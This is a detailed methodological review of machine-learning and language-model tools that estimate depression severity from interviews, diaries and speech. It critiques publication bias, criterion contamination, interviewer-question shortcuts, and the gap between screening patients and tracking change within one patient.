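If the logarithm is natural, the default in most statistical software, the predicted accuracy for Alzheimer's disease falls from 86% with 50 people to 77% with 500. More data should make a model better, or at least no worse, so Berisha and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and to publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to stay unpublished. Estimates from small samples vary more, so the luckiest small studies report the highest accuracies, and journals tend to accept those studies.

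Large studies may also recruit more varied patients, including milder cases, who are harder to classify. True accuracy would then fall with sample size even if every team published all its results, and the regression cannot distinguish this effect from selective publication.

Saidi and colleagues turned the overfitting and publication-bias explanation into a model. A team with n people obtains the accuracy

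y = A + a·nᵇ + w

where A is the best accuracy that unlimited data would allow. Both a and b are negative, so the second term is a shortfall that shrinks as n grows. The last term, w, is random, with a mean of z/√n for overfitting and a standard deviation of c/√n. The team publishes only if y exceeds a threshold.

One of their simulations used A = 0.78, a = −1.24, b = −0.76, z = 0.45 and c = 0.50. If teams publish only accuracies above 0.80, these values give the following averages:

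| People | True accuracy | With overfitting | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Published accuracy falls as sample size grows, even though true accuracy rises. Saidi and colleagues estimate the true curve from published results. For brain scans, they estimated an accuracy limit of 0.88 for Alzheimer's disease, and a later study of 85,721 scans reported 0.91. For schizophrenia they estimated 0.73, and a study of 1,100 people reported 0.80. Both reported results lie within Saidi and colleagues' confidence intervals. For autism they estimated 0.87, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.93, but a study of 1,026 people reported 0.75, which is below that interval. They suggest that the autism study could have used a better model, but their correction may also have removed too little of the bias.

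None of their data concern depression. Their correction also assumes that overfitting fades as samples grow, but the effect of some kinds of leakage does not. If a model can predict the diagnosis from a variable that stands in for it, a larger sample will not remove that advantage.

### Publication bias in studies of depression

Fisher and colleagues tested for publication bias in depression research and concluded that it was minimal. They pooled 43 results, covering 40,983 texts or people, and found an average accuracy of 80%. Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report systematically better results, was not significant (p = 0.25). A second method estimated that no studies were missing, and sample size did not predict accuracy.

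Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, reached a similar result for 15 models with a pooled correlation of 0.605. However, Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, found evidence of publication bias (p = 0.005) in the AUCs of the 20 depression studies they analysed, which were not limited to text.

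Fisher and colleagues' result is less reassuring than it seems because of how they assembled their data. They kept one result per dataset, which is sensible because results from the same people are not independent, but it meant their tests could not detect selection among the dozens of models built on DAIC-WOZ. They also took the best model from each paper, which can raise the accuracy of large and small studies alike, and Egger's test would miss this.

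When Maran and colleagues pooled their speech studies, accuracy was 81% using each study's highest-scoring model and 66% using its lowest-scoring one. Some of the lower-scoring models were truly worse, so the 15-point gap overstates the effect of luck.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of participants who are depressed, which can hide a relationship between accuracy and sample size. One large study in Fisher and colleagues' review used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, of whom 127 were depressed. Its accuracy was 92.5%, but classifying every patient as not depressed would have given 97%, and its AUC was 0.54. A study like this makes large samples look accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem, and the pooled balanced accuracy was only 71%.

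Differences between studies are a bigger obstacle than publication bias. Fisher and colleagues estimate that 98% of the variation in accuracy reflects real differences between studies and only 2% sampling error. Their figures imply that the true accuracy in a new setting could be from about 51% to 94%. The source of the text explained about 14% of this variation. Accuracy was 84% for structured interviews and 70% for conversations with therapists, though only two studies used the latter. The average of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular model will work in a particular clinic.

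### How much data is enough?

Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of sample size in *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*. They work at Ellipsis Health, which had collected more than 65,000 speech samples with depression labels. They tested 30 combinations of training and test set sizes, running each 25 times, with one model based on words and another on sound.

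Test sets of fewer than about 1,000 samples gave noisy AUCs even when the training set was large, and the models needed at least 2,000 training samples for stable results. The pattern was similar for the word and sound models, and it also held for a test set with a different age range.

The figure for test sets is consistent with a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC. If 30% of people screen positive and the AUC is 0.80, the 95% margin is about ±0.15 with 50 test people and ±0.03 with 1,000. However, Rutowski and colleagues counted samples, not people, and several samples from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

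Most depression datasets are far smaller. In Fisher and colleagues' review, the median dataset outside the DAIC family had 210 texts. The training minimum may not apply to every method. Rutowski and colleagues trained models directly on speech data, whereas Lee and colleagues' regression had only 23 ratings as inputs, and a language model prompted without training needs no training interviews. All of these methods still need enough people in the test set. With errors like those of Lee and colleagues, a margin of ±0.25 points on the MAE would require about 300 test participants, more than E-DAIC has in total.

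## When the interview already asks about the symptoms

A model can predict depression severity accurately for hundreds of new people and still be of little use, because the test interviews may already contain the answers. Suppose a psychiatrist asks, "Have you slept badly nearly every night?", the patient says yes, and the psychiatrist marks the sleep symptom as present. To predict this score from the transcript, a model only has to detect the "yes". Psychologists call this criterion contamination, meaning that the outcome to be predicted (the criterion) comes partly from the information the model receives.

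Contamination is present in every transcript, including those of people outside the training data. A proper split of the data therefore does not remove it, as it would leakage, and nested cross-validation cannot detect it. Even a language model that was never trained on the dataset predicts more accurately because of it.

Contamination can also make a model more accurate than measurement error would normally allow. If a patient misunderstands a question and wrongly answers yes, the mistake raises both the severity score and the model's prediction.

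### The same people in two interviews

Studies of contaminated transcripts tend to report high accuracy. In one study, predictions of PHQ-9 scores from spoken answers to the PHQ-9 questions correlated with the real scores at 0.73. In another study, predictions from Facebook posts correlated with depression scores at 0.37. The two studies used different people, scales and models, so the gap could have other causes. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, therefore compared two kinds of interview with the same people.

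Li and colleagues interviewed 110 university students twice in one session. The first was a life-history interview, similar to an initial clinic appointment, with 31 broad questions about education, relationships, sleep and eating, health, and coping. The second was a diagnostic interview with ten yes/no questions about symptoms of major depression in the past two weeks and the distress they caused. The number of yes answers was the score to predict. The researchers used three language models, without training them on the data, to judge whether each transcript showed each symptom. Stronger models have since been released.

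| Model | Interview | Correlation with diagnostic score | R² | MAE | Correlation with PHQ-9 | Rank correlation with PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Diagnostic | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Life history | 0.57 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Diagnostic | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Life history | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
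| Llama 3 70B | Diagnostic | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | Life history | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Models given transcripts of the diagnostic interview almost reproduced the interviewers' scores, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90. The scores had an internal consistency of 0.66, which would limit the correlation to about 0.81 if the models' predictions did not share the scores' errors. Internal consistency can understate the reliability of a score that combines very different symptoms, but correlations above that limit are what one would expect if the models also copied the errors.

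The life-history results were weaker, especially for individual symptoms. The students had 1.8 symptoms on average, so answering "no" to every question would have been right about 82% of the time, while the models were right 76 to 79%. The models were better at telling which students had many symptoms. Their totals correlated with the diagnostic score at 0.56 to 0.63, about as well as the students' own totals on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire (0.58), even though the conversations were mostly about other things.

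Li and colleagues then gave the models the PHQ-9 questions and compared their estimates with the questionnaires the students had filled in. Estimates from the diagnostic interview no longer correlated better than those from the life history (0.50 to 0.54 against 0.49 to 0.55). The interviewers' scores correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so a model that matched those scores perfectly would have done little better.

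The two interviews differ more on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. With all three models, the correlation is 0.06 to 0.11 higher for the diagnostic interview. Chance could explain this gap, since a correlation of about 0.55 among 110 people has a standard error of about 0.07. The agreement between the models adds little evidence that the gap is real, because all three used the same transcripts.

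The design may also have favoured the life-history interview. The students filled in the PHQ-9 before either interview, which could have prompted them to mention their symptoms. The life-history interview also asked directly about sleep and appetite, which the PHQ-9 covers. To check whether this overlap affected the results, Li and colleagues removed each symptom in turn. Leaving out sleep or appetite changed the correlation by about 0.04 at most, but they did not report removing both together.

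The models' false alarms on the life histories often came from mentions of past distress, such as a remark about getting better. When Li and colleagues changed the models' weakly supported "yes" answers to "no", R² rose from 0.27 to 0.35 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.16 to 0.34 for GPT-4o. Few of these students had many symptoms, and the comparison might differ among patients with severe depression.

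### Agreement between raters, or validity

Li and colleagues conclude that the two interviews test different things. A model that scores a diagnostic interview acts as a second rater, so its correlation with the interviewer measures reliability, which is whether two raters given the same answers produce the same score. If the model works from a different conversation, the correlation measures validity, which is whether the model can detect depression by a different method. They argue that 0.90 should be compared with figures for agreement between raters, and that 0.57 is high for two different methods of assessment, where psychologists usually consider anything above 0.30 strong.

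Contamination is not a problem if the tool will only score structured depression interviews. Drug trials already employ trained people to conduct these interviews, and a tool for scoring them doesn't have to work on life stories. Its accuracy on structured interviews is the relevant figure, but that figure does not show that the tool can detect depression in ordinary conversation. Fisher and colleagues found that models are more accurate on structured interviews than on therapy sessions, and contamination may partly explain the difference.

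A model used as a second rater saves only the work of scoring, because someone still has to conduct the interview, which often takes longer than a questionnaire. Its main potential benefit is catching mistakes in the first rater's scores, and a high correlation with human ratings does not show that it can do this.

### Models that score clinical interviews

In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on 1,602 interviews from drug trials. The MADRS covers ten symptoms, each scored from 0 to 6. In each interview, a trained rater spent about 40 minutes asking scripted questions about them, and a separate team of reviewers later scored the recording again. The software transcribes the recording, has GPT-4.1 sort the dialogue by symptom, and scores each symptom with a smaller language model fine-tuned on 1,100 of the interviews.

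No patient appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets. On the 251 test interviews, the predicted totals had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the reviewers' totals and an MAE of 2.96 points on the 60-point scale.

The software was much worse at finding faulty ratings. The reviewers had judged 60 of 610 interviews problematic, and each test used half of the interviews, including 30 of the problematic ones. A classifier compared the rater's scores with the software's and flagged about 44 interviews on average, including only 8 of the 30 problematic ones. Flagging 44 at random would have caught about 4.

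When the classifier used the reviewers' scores instead of the software's, it flagged about 36 interviews, of which 24 were problematic. That comparison is flawed because the reviewers based their verdicts on the gaps between their own scores and the rater's, and the classifier received those same gaps. Even so, software that finds about a quarter of the faulty ratings can't replace the reviewers. The software's typical error of 3 points is probably too large to pick out a rater's mistake, though it barely affects the ranking of patients whose scores vary widely.

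Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTS*, report a more favourable result for the Hamilton scale. They assigned each symptom to its own prompted language model and tested the system on 204 interviews in two formats. When they added detailed scoring conventions to the prompts, the intraclass correlation with human ratings reached 0.877. This measure has a maximum of 1 and, in the form they used, falls if one rater scores consistently higher than the other.

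An expert with 13 years' experience then re-rated the interviews with the largest discrepancies, without seeing the earlier scores. The software's totals differed from the expert's by 22 points in all, compared with 26 for the original raters. This difference is too small to show that the software was better, but it suggests that when a person and the software disagree sharply, the person is not always wrong.

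*LLAMADRS*, by Kebe, Girard and colleagues, tested 25 open language models on 541 MADRS interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. The models were given prompts but were not trained on these interviews. They usually did better when asked to rate each symptom from the relevant part of the transcript, with the ratings then added up, than when asked for a total score. For Qwen 2.5 72B, this reduced the mean absolute error from 5.53 to 3.80.

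The errors for individual symptoms are consistent with contamination. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by 0.50 points on reduced appetite, which patients describe in reply to a direct question, and by 0.94 on apparent sadness, which raters judge partly from the patient's face and posture. The gap may also reflect differences in how widely patients' scores varied on the two symptoms.

Kebe and colleagues count an average error (MAE) below 6 points as clinically acceptable, a threshold they adapted from research on how much change in a patient's score matters. But even with an MAE of 4, about 23% of patients would get a score more than 6 points off, if the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero.

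### Did the MADRS-BERT folds keep patients apart?

In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a German language model on interviews from a psychiatric hospital in Zurich to create MADRS-BERT. They split each interview into one segment per symptom, leaving out apparent sadness. The model's mean absolute error was 0.7 to 1.0 points per symptom, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for always predicting the average.

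Weber and colleagues did not group the data by patient when they split it into folds. The 65 real interviews came from 44 patients, 21 of whom took part twice, so segments from a patient's two interviews could be in both the training and test data. Segments from a single interview apparently could be too, since the reported fold sizes are counts of segments.

Weber and colleagues defend this by noting that the interviews were four to five weeks apart, when the patient's condition might have changed, and that the segments describe symptoms and rarely include personal details. Their argument is plausible, because a segment in which a patient describes sleeping three hours a night already reveals the sleep score, so recognising the patient would add little. Fodor and colleagues also got accurate scores without using the same patients for training and testing. But depressive symptoms tend to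 occur together, so a model that linked segments from one patient could use the severity of one symptom to predict another. Grouping the folds by patient would have shown whether this affected the results.

The synthetic data may matter more. To fill in scores that were rare among the patients, the researchers added 61 invented interviews, some drafted by ChatGPT-4o. These were also in the test folds, so nearly half of the test interviews had been written to illustrate particular scores, which probably makes them easier to score than what patients say. An earlier version of the paper, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues' *Towards Precision Psychiatry*, reported that the similarity between real and invented text averaged 0.61 but reached 1, the maximum, for some pairs.

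The invented interviews also made the baseline easier to beat, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6, always predicting the average gives an MAE of 1.71, almost exactly the 1.70 they report for the baseline. Real patients' scores were less evenly spread, so the model's improvement over the baseline does not show how much it would improve on guessing in a hospital.

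### The interviewer's questions as a shortcut

In DAIC-WOZ, participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview, so their scores did not come from the interview. The transcripts still contain a shortcut, because the questions from Ellie, the virtual interviewer, depend on what the participant has just said. People who report a past diagnosis of depression get follow-up questions that others do not. For example, Ellie asked one participant, who had been diagnosed at about the age of ten, "do you still go to therapy now" and then "why did you stop". A model can predict a history of depression from these questions alone.

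Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested the extent of this by training some models on only the participants' words and others on only Ellie's. Ellie's words average 190 per interview and come from a stock of 191 prompts. The models were either graph networks, which rely on keywords and ignore their order, or Longformer, a language model for long texts. They tested the models on the 35 development interviews and reported F1, which combines the share of a model's labels for a group that are correct with the share of that group's members it finds. The figures here average the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. The last column gives the number of errors, calculated from the published scores for the two groups.

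| Model | Words used | F1 | Errors in 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | Both, depressed only if the two models agree | 0.90 | 3 |
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 |

Ellie's words were at least as useful as the participants', and the 0.90 was the highest text-only result on these interviews at the time. Using Ellie's words improved the graph network's result by only one interview, which is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that a Longformer trained only on the second half of Ellie's words, where she asks about mental health history, did as well as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half reached only 0.60. In the therapy example, the graph network relied on four of Ellie's questions but not on "have you been diagnosed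 with depression", which she also asks people who answer no.

The follow-up, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), also used the official test interviews, which had played no part in choosing the models. On DAIC-WOZ, the graph network's F1 fell to 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participants'. Longformer did worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68). On E-DAIC, Longformer scored 0.56 with Ellie's words and 0.40 with the participants', which is about what labelling everyone "not depressed" would give if 30% were depressed. The shortcut is therefore real, but its size depends on the model and the dataset, and the 2024 figures probably overstate it.

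The largest gap came from ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls, in which human interviewers were supposed to say little. Longformer reached 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. The interviewers may have spoken differently to people they knew or suspected were patients. Transcription errors may also have contributed. Watawana and colleagues obtained the interviewers' words in ANDROIDS and E-DAIC by transcribing the gaps between the participants' turns. In one E-DAIC transcript, the interviewer's words include "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that speech-recognition software can produce from silence. If depressed people pause for longer, such errors could reveal who is depressed.

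A clinician's follow-up questions contain information about the patient, but they reflect what the clinician has already learned or suspects, so a model that relies on them reproduces that suspicion as a score. It may also fail with an interviewer who follows a different script. Ellie's questions may partly explain why Ishikawa and Duke's prompted model, which had the full dialogue, beat their network trained on the participants' answers alone, although the two models also differ in other ways.

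Removing the interviewer's turns is an easy precaution, but it leaves the participant's disclosures in the transcript. A participant who says "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" reveals as much as Ellie's question did. A stricter check would be to delete the whole exchange about diagnosis and treatment and measure how much accuracy remains.

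## Telling patients from healthy people, and tracking change in one patient

A model's accuracy depends on which people the researchers compared, even if the transcripts contain none of the questionnaire's answers. A clinic could use a depression score for three tasks. Screening means telling depressed people from healthy ones. Ranking means ordering diagnosed patients by severity, for example to decide who needs an appointment first. Tracking means following one patient over time, to notice a relapse or check whether a treatment is working.

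Screening is usually the easiest task, because patients differ more from healthy people than from one another. Tracking is usually the hardest, because one person's score often changes little from week to week. Many studies recruit both patients and healthy volunteers and report a single R² for everyone, which mixes the three tasks.

Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026) attempted all three on the same recordings in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*. Each week, an app asked German-speaking adults how they had felt in the past week, and they answered freely for one to three minutes. The researchers collected 3,151 diaries from 284 people, 128 with current or past major depression and 156 healthy controls. They paired each diary with the BDI questionnaire closest in time, up to a week away. A support vector regression predicted the BDI score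 from an embedding of the transcript, in nested cross-validation that kept each person's diaries in the same fold.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| All diaries together, patients and controls | R² 0.34 for the best single model, 0.41 for two combined |
| Screening: patient or control? | AUC 0.77 |
| Ranking: patients only | R² 0.20 |
| Tracking: has this person got worse since the last diary? | Near chance for rises of at least 3 or 5 points, modestly better for at least 7 |

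### What the diagnosis alone would predict

Suppose a receptionist without any model looks up whether each speaker is a patient or a control, and predicts the average score of that group. Patients' diaries have an average BDI score of 12.14 and controls' diaries 3.47, a gap of 8.67 points. Patients recorded 40% of the diaries and controls 60%. The variance between two groups is the product of their shares times the squared gap, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 8.03, so the receptionist would achieve

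R² = (0.40 × 0.60 × 8.67²) ÷ 8.03² ≈ 0.28

The receptionist's root mean squared error would be about 6.8 points, compared with 6.4 for the best single speech model and 8.0 for always predicting the average.

Most of the speech model's R² of 0.34 must come from signs of how people were feeling, rather than from detecting the diagnosis. The model separated patients from controls with an AUC of only 0.77, probably because many of the patients were in remission and talked much like the controls. A model that could only detect the diagnosis that well would reach an R² of roughly 0.06, if its scores were normally distributed. But a psychiatric clinic already knows who has a diagnosis, so the baseline to beat there is an R² of 0.28, and a model that only does better than predicting the average score may add little.

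In the patients-only analysis, which removes this advantage, R² fell to 0.20 and the MAE was 6.74 points, compared with 4.65 for the best single model on patients and controls together. Always predicting the average score of the whole sample gave an MAE of 6.24 on the mixed group, which is lower than the model's error among patients. Including controls lowers the MAE because most of their scores are close to 3.5. The patients-only model was also trained on fewer people, which may explain some of the drop in R².

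Differences among patients' diaries make up about 55% of all the variance in the study. If the receptionist used the patients-only model for patients and the group average for controls, the result would be

0.28 + 0.55 × 0.20 ≈ 0.39

That is almost the 0.41 of the best combination, and it takes nothing from the controls' speech.

The patients-only analysis can't separate changes within a person, which Emden and colleagues say it emphasises, from stable differences between the 128 patients. Some of these patients were usually well and others usually ill, so an R² of 0.20 could come entirely from differences between them.

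The topics people talked about suggest how this might happen. The researchers sorted the diaries into six themes. One, about school and teaching, had 343 diaries from 45 people, with an average BDI score of 2.0. Another, about distress and treatment, had 412 diaries from 40 people, with an average of 12.9. Predicting each diary's score from its theme alone would give an R² of about 0.16. A teacher probably talks about school in good weeks and bad, so a model that has learned to associate school with low scores may keep predicting a low score after the teacher becomes depressed. A few people also had a large influence on these averages, since half of the participants recorded no more than two diaries and one recorded 282.

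### How the researchers chose the best combination

The 0.41 is probably slightly too high, because the folds used for testing had already influenced which models were combined. Emden and colleagues ran six text embeddings on the full sample and kept the two that did best, Qwen3-8B and multilingual-E5. They paired these with each other and with five other kinds of feature, then tested the 11 pairs on the same outer folds.

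Picking the best of six single models is unlikely to have inflated R² much. The best model's R² had a standard deviation of 0.08 across the five folds, so the standard error of its average is about 0.04. If the six models' results correlate at 0.8, picking the best one raises R² by only about 0.02.

The improvement from 0.34 to 0.41 is also less certain than it seems. The researchers call it statistically significant, using a test that randomly flips the sign of the difference in each fold. Five folds allow only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. If they ran the test on the five outer folds, as they describe, the p-value could not have been below the usual threshold of 0.05.

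A bigger problem is that they chose the pairs on the full sample and then applied them unchanged to the patients. This favors models that separate patients from controls. Qwen3-8B was the best single model on the full sample, but multilingual-E5 was better among patients. A clinic that wants to rank its patients should choose its model by performance among patients.

### Calibration and limits of agreement

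To check calibration, Emden and colleagues pooled the predictions from the outer folds and fitted a line to estimate actual scores from predicted ones. If the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, diaries with a predicted score of 20 have an average actual score of 20. The best single model had a slope close to 1, and its predictions were only 0.28 points too low on average.

A clinician usually has a prediction for one patient and needs to know how far it could be from the actual score. The limits of agreement estimate this range. They are the average difference between actual and predicted scores, plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of those differences, and they contain about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normally distributed. Here they ran from −12.26 to +12.82 points, so a person with a predicted score of 15 (mild depression) could have an actual score anywhere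 from 3 (minimal) to 28 (the top of the moderate band).

The researchers write that predictions typically fall within one severity band. The mild band runs only from 14 to 19, so a typical error of 4.65 points can move someone from the middle of it into the band above or below. The errors also grew with severity, so the limits are too wide for people who are well and too narrow for those who are severely ill.

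### Why severe depression gets too low a score

The model gave people with severe depression scores that were too low. Every calibrated model with modest accuracy does this, because when a transcript is only weakly informative, the prediction with the smallest squared error lies close to the average. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean. For a calibrated model and a linear relationship, people with an actual score of y get an average prediction of

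ȳ + R² × (y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the average score of the sample. With an average of 7 and an R² of 0.34, people with a BDI score of 37 get an average prediction of 7 + 0.34 × 30 ≈ 17. They are severely depressed, and the model would place them in the mild band. The patients-only model does no better, at 12.1 + 0.20 × 24.9 ≈ 17.

Predictions for severely depressed patients can be too low on average even when the calibration slope is 1. Calibration is judged by whether the actual scores of people who received the same prediction average out correctly, whereas this underestimate appears when people are grouped by their actual score.

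Emden and colleagues describe the underestimation as mild. It may be larger than it looks on their graph, which plots each diary at the midpoint between its actual and predicted scores. A diary with an actual score of 37 and a prediction of 17 appears at 27, in the moderate band. The formula is only approximate for BDI scores, which are skewed, so the true shortfall could be smaller than 20 points.

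For screening, lowering the cut-off is better than stretching the predictions away from the average. A lower cut-off catches more severely depressed people but also causes more false alarms. Dividing each prediction's distance from the average by 0.34 would give severely depressed people the right score on average, but it would stretch the errors too. The root mean squared error would rise to about 11 points, compared with 8.0 from always predicting the average.

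The direction of the error depends on the sample. In Tieleman and colleagues' sample, where most people were depressed, the people who were well got scores that were too high.

### The error in a change score

To track a patient, a clinician subtracts the previous prediction from the new one, and the result contains the errors of both. If each prediction's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the two errors correlate at c, the error in the change has a standard deviation of

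σ × √(2 × (1 − c))

If a model always scores a reserved patient five points too low, the change it measures between two weeks is still right, because the repeated error cancels out. The limits of agreement imply that the error in a single score has a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The error in the change between two scores then has a standard deviation of 9.1 points if the two errors are unrelated, 6.4 if they correlate at 0.5 and 4.0 if they correlate at 0.8. Detecting a worsening of 7 points with 95% confidence would require a correlation of about 0.84. This correlation can't be calculated from the limits of agreement, so researchers have to measure the accuracy of change scores directly.

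The questionnaire's own scores are also noisy. Psychotherapy researchers use the reliable change index to decide whether a difference is larger than measurement error would produce. With a standard deviation SD and a reliability r, a change counts as reliable if it exceeds

1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

This gives 8.2 points for the patients in the German study, assuming a reliability of 0.90. For the second edition of the BDI, *Cognitive Bias Modification Using Mental Imagery for Depression* used a threshold of 7.16 points, and *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy in Primary Care* used 10.85.

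Emden and colleagues tested tracking in people who had recorded at least ten diaries. They trained a separate model on each person's diaries to predict the change in BDI score since the previous diary. The models were near chance at detecting rises of at least 3 or 5 points, which is unsurprising because changes that small are often noise in the questionnaire. A rise of at least 7 points is a fairer test, and there the models did modestly better than chance.

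The design made tracking harder than it needed to be. Some of the personal models were trained on only about ten diaries, and a questionnaire filled in up to a week before or after the diary may describe a different mood. The poor results, which the researchers call "negative but informative", therefore don't prove that a person's words contain no information about change.

Even so, they propose using the system to track changes, for example by flagging rises of 7 to 10 points, and advise against using single estimates for diagnosis. They justify this by the average error of about 4.5 points. But that is the error in single scores, and it is a poor guide to the error in changes unless the errors repeat from week to week. They are right that a single estimate is too imprecise for a diagnosis, but their own tests give little reason to think that changes are more reliable. They also write that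 tracking within a person needs further work, which fits their evidence better than the proposal does.

### Tracking simulated clients

Real therapy transcripts with a depression score for every session are rare. Li, He and Wu (2026) simulated them in *LongCounsel-8*. Language models wrote both the counsellor's and the client's words in 7,749 series of five sessions, with each session written to express a preset PHQ-8 score. The scores followed the rise and fall of real people's depression over a year. The researchers then trained or adapted existing methods to score the transcripts, including those of Milintsevich and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues. The table shows results on one of the three datasets. Its last column shows how often each method got the direction of change right when the true score changed by five points or more.

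| Method | MAE, single session | MAE, change between sessions | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on transcript embeddings | 2.59 | 3.06 | 83% |
| Milintsevich and colleagues | 2.70 | 3.25 | 83% |
| Lee and colleagues | 3.22 | 3.22 | 76% |
| Lee and colleagues, also reading earlier sessions | 3.25 | 2.83 | 64% |
| Best baseline that ignores the dialogue | 3.90 | 2.48 | 56% |

Every method beat the baseline on single sessions, but none predicted the size of changes between sessions better than a baseline that always predicted no change. About 77% of the variance in scores was between clients, and consecutive sessions differed by only 2.48 points on average. A method could therefore do well on single sessions by estimating each client's usual severity. Predicting each client's true average for every session would have given an MAE of 1.70, lower than any method in the table.

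A baseline that always predicts no change is hard to beat, because most simulated clients changed little. The methods did detect large changes, and the best method got the direction of these changes right 83% of the time. They were much worse at detecting when a client crossed the screening cut-off of 10. No method detected more than 40% of the crossings in the two larger datasets, because most sessions around a crossing had scores within three points of the cut-off.

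Giving Lee and colleagues' method the earlier sessions as well as the current one lowered its average error in estimating the size of changes, but mainly because the estimated changes became smaller. When clients improved by about seven points, the method estimated an average improvement of 2.3 points from the current session alone and 0.4 points with the earlier ones. Li, He and Wu suggest that symptoms described in earlier sessions keep the severity estimate high after the client has recovered. A clinician who chose the version with the lower average error would therefore miss more recoveries.

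Real patients may be harder to track than these simulated clients, because the researchers gave the model playing each client prepared cues for showing symptoms. Two of the datasets also used some of the same client profiles in training and test data, though with different scores, but the main result held on a smaller split with no shared profiles.

### Tracking real patients

Min and colleagues followed their 92 patients with bipolar disorder in Seoul for a year. Because everyone was a patient, their AUC of 0.76 for detecting moderate to severe depression measures how well the classifier ranked patients against one another. To track change, they gave a second classifier the differences in speech features between consecutive visits. It detected recurrences, defined as a rise in the Hamilton score from below 17 to 17 or more, with an AUC of 0.70.

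Only 24 of the 212 pairs of visits contained a recurrence, so the 95% margin of error on that AUC is about ±0.12. At the chosen threshold, the classifier would have detected about 12 of the 24 recurrences and falsely flagged about 29 of the other 188 pairs. When the researchers added 44 recordings from patients with major depression, the AUC for ranking barely changed (0.75), but the AUC for tracking fell to 0.505.

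Words alone had an AUC of 0.70 for ranking, but their AUC of 0.34 for tracking was worse than guessing. Min and colleagues think this happened because of how they defined recurrence. Patients who were already severely depressed talked more about death as they got worse, but they could not be counted as having a recurrence because they had already passed the threshold. When the researchers counted any rise of at least 50% as a recurrence, the AUC for words rose to 0.63. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and combining sound and words gave an AUC of only 0.55 under the new definition.

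### When a marker means something different within one person

A word that distinguishes depressed people from others need not become more common when one person's mood worsens. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, studied words such as "always", "never" and "completely". For two weeks, 144 German speakers recorded themselves three times a day and rated their depressed mood on an 11-point scale. A third had major depression, a third had milder symptoms and a third had never been depressed.

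Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the words used by people with major depression and 1.60% of those used by people who had never been depressed. People who used one percentage point more of them rated their depressed mood about 0.31 points higher. But when the same person used one percentage point more in a recording with a negative tone, their rating was about 0.04 points lower. A model trained on differences between people would associate these words with more severe depression, so it would wrongly raise its estimate when a patient used more of them in such a recording.

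The effect within a person is tiny, so this marker alone would do little harm. Bauer and colleagues suggest that absolute statements may relieve distress briefly and worsen it later, because the words were associated with slightly more depressed mood 12 to 24 hours later. The most common word on their list, "ganz", can mean either "completely" or "quite", which complicates this interpretation. Absolutist words also did not predict how much Hamilton scores changed over the two weeks, although the scores hardly changed.

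Some speech features may not help either to rank people by depression severity or to track change in one person. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) measured prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, word by word. Averaged over many words, the measures were consistent for each speaker but had no detectable association with PHQ-8 scores, either between people or within the same person.

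Adapting a model to each patient could help with tracking, but a lower error doesn't show that it does. *Personalized vs. population-based speech models for multi-dimensional mental health prediction* (Tasnim, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general model of speech sounds to each of 19 young people. The adapted model's root mean squared error was 6.95 on a depression scale from 0 to 42, on which the scores had a standard deviation of 7.80. As with Hartnagel and colleagues' inpatients, the model could have achieved an error below the standard deviation just by learning each person's usual score.

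### Predicting who will improve

Forecasting whether a patient will improve is a different task from tracking change. Ku, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth*, asked 68 young people in Hong Kong with Hamilton scores of at least 8 to record voice diaries for a week. Their best models predicted who would score below 8 afterwards (AUC 0.88) and who would move to a lower severity band (AUC 0.86).

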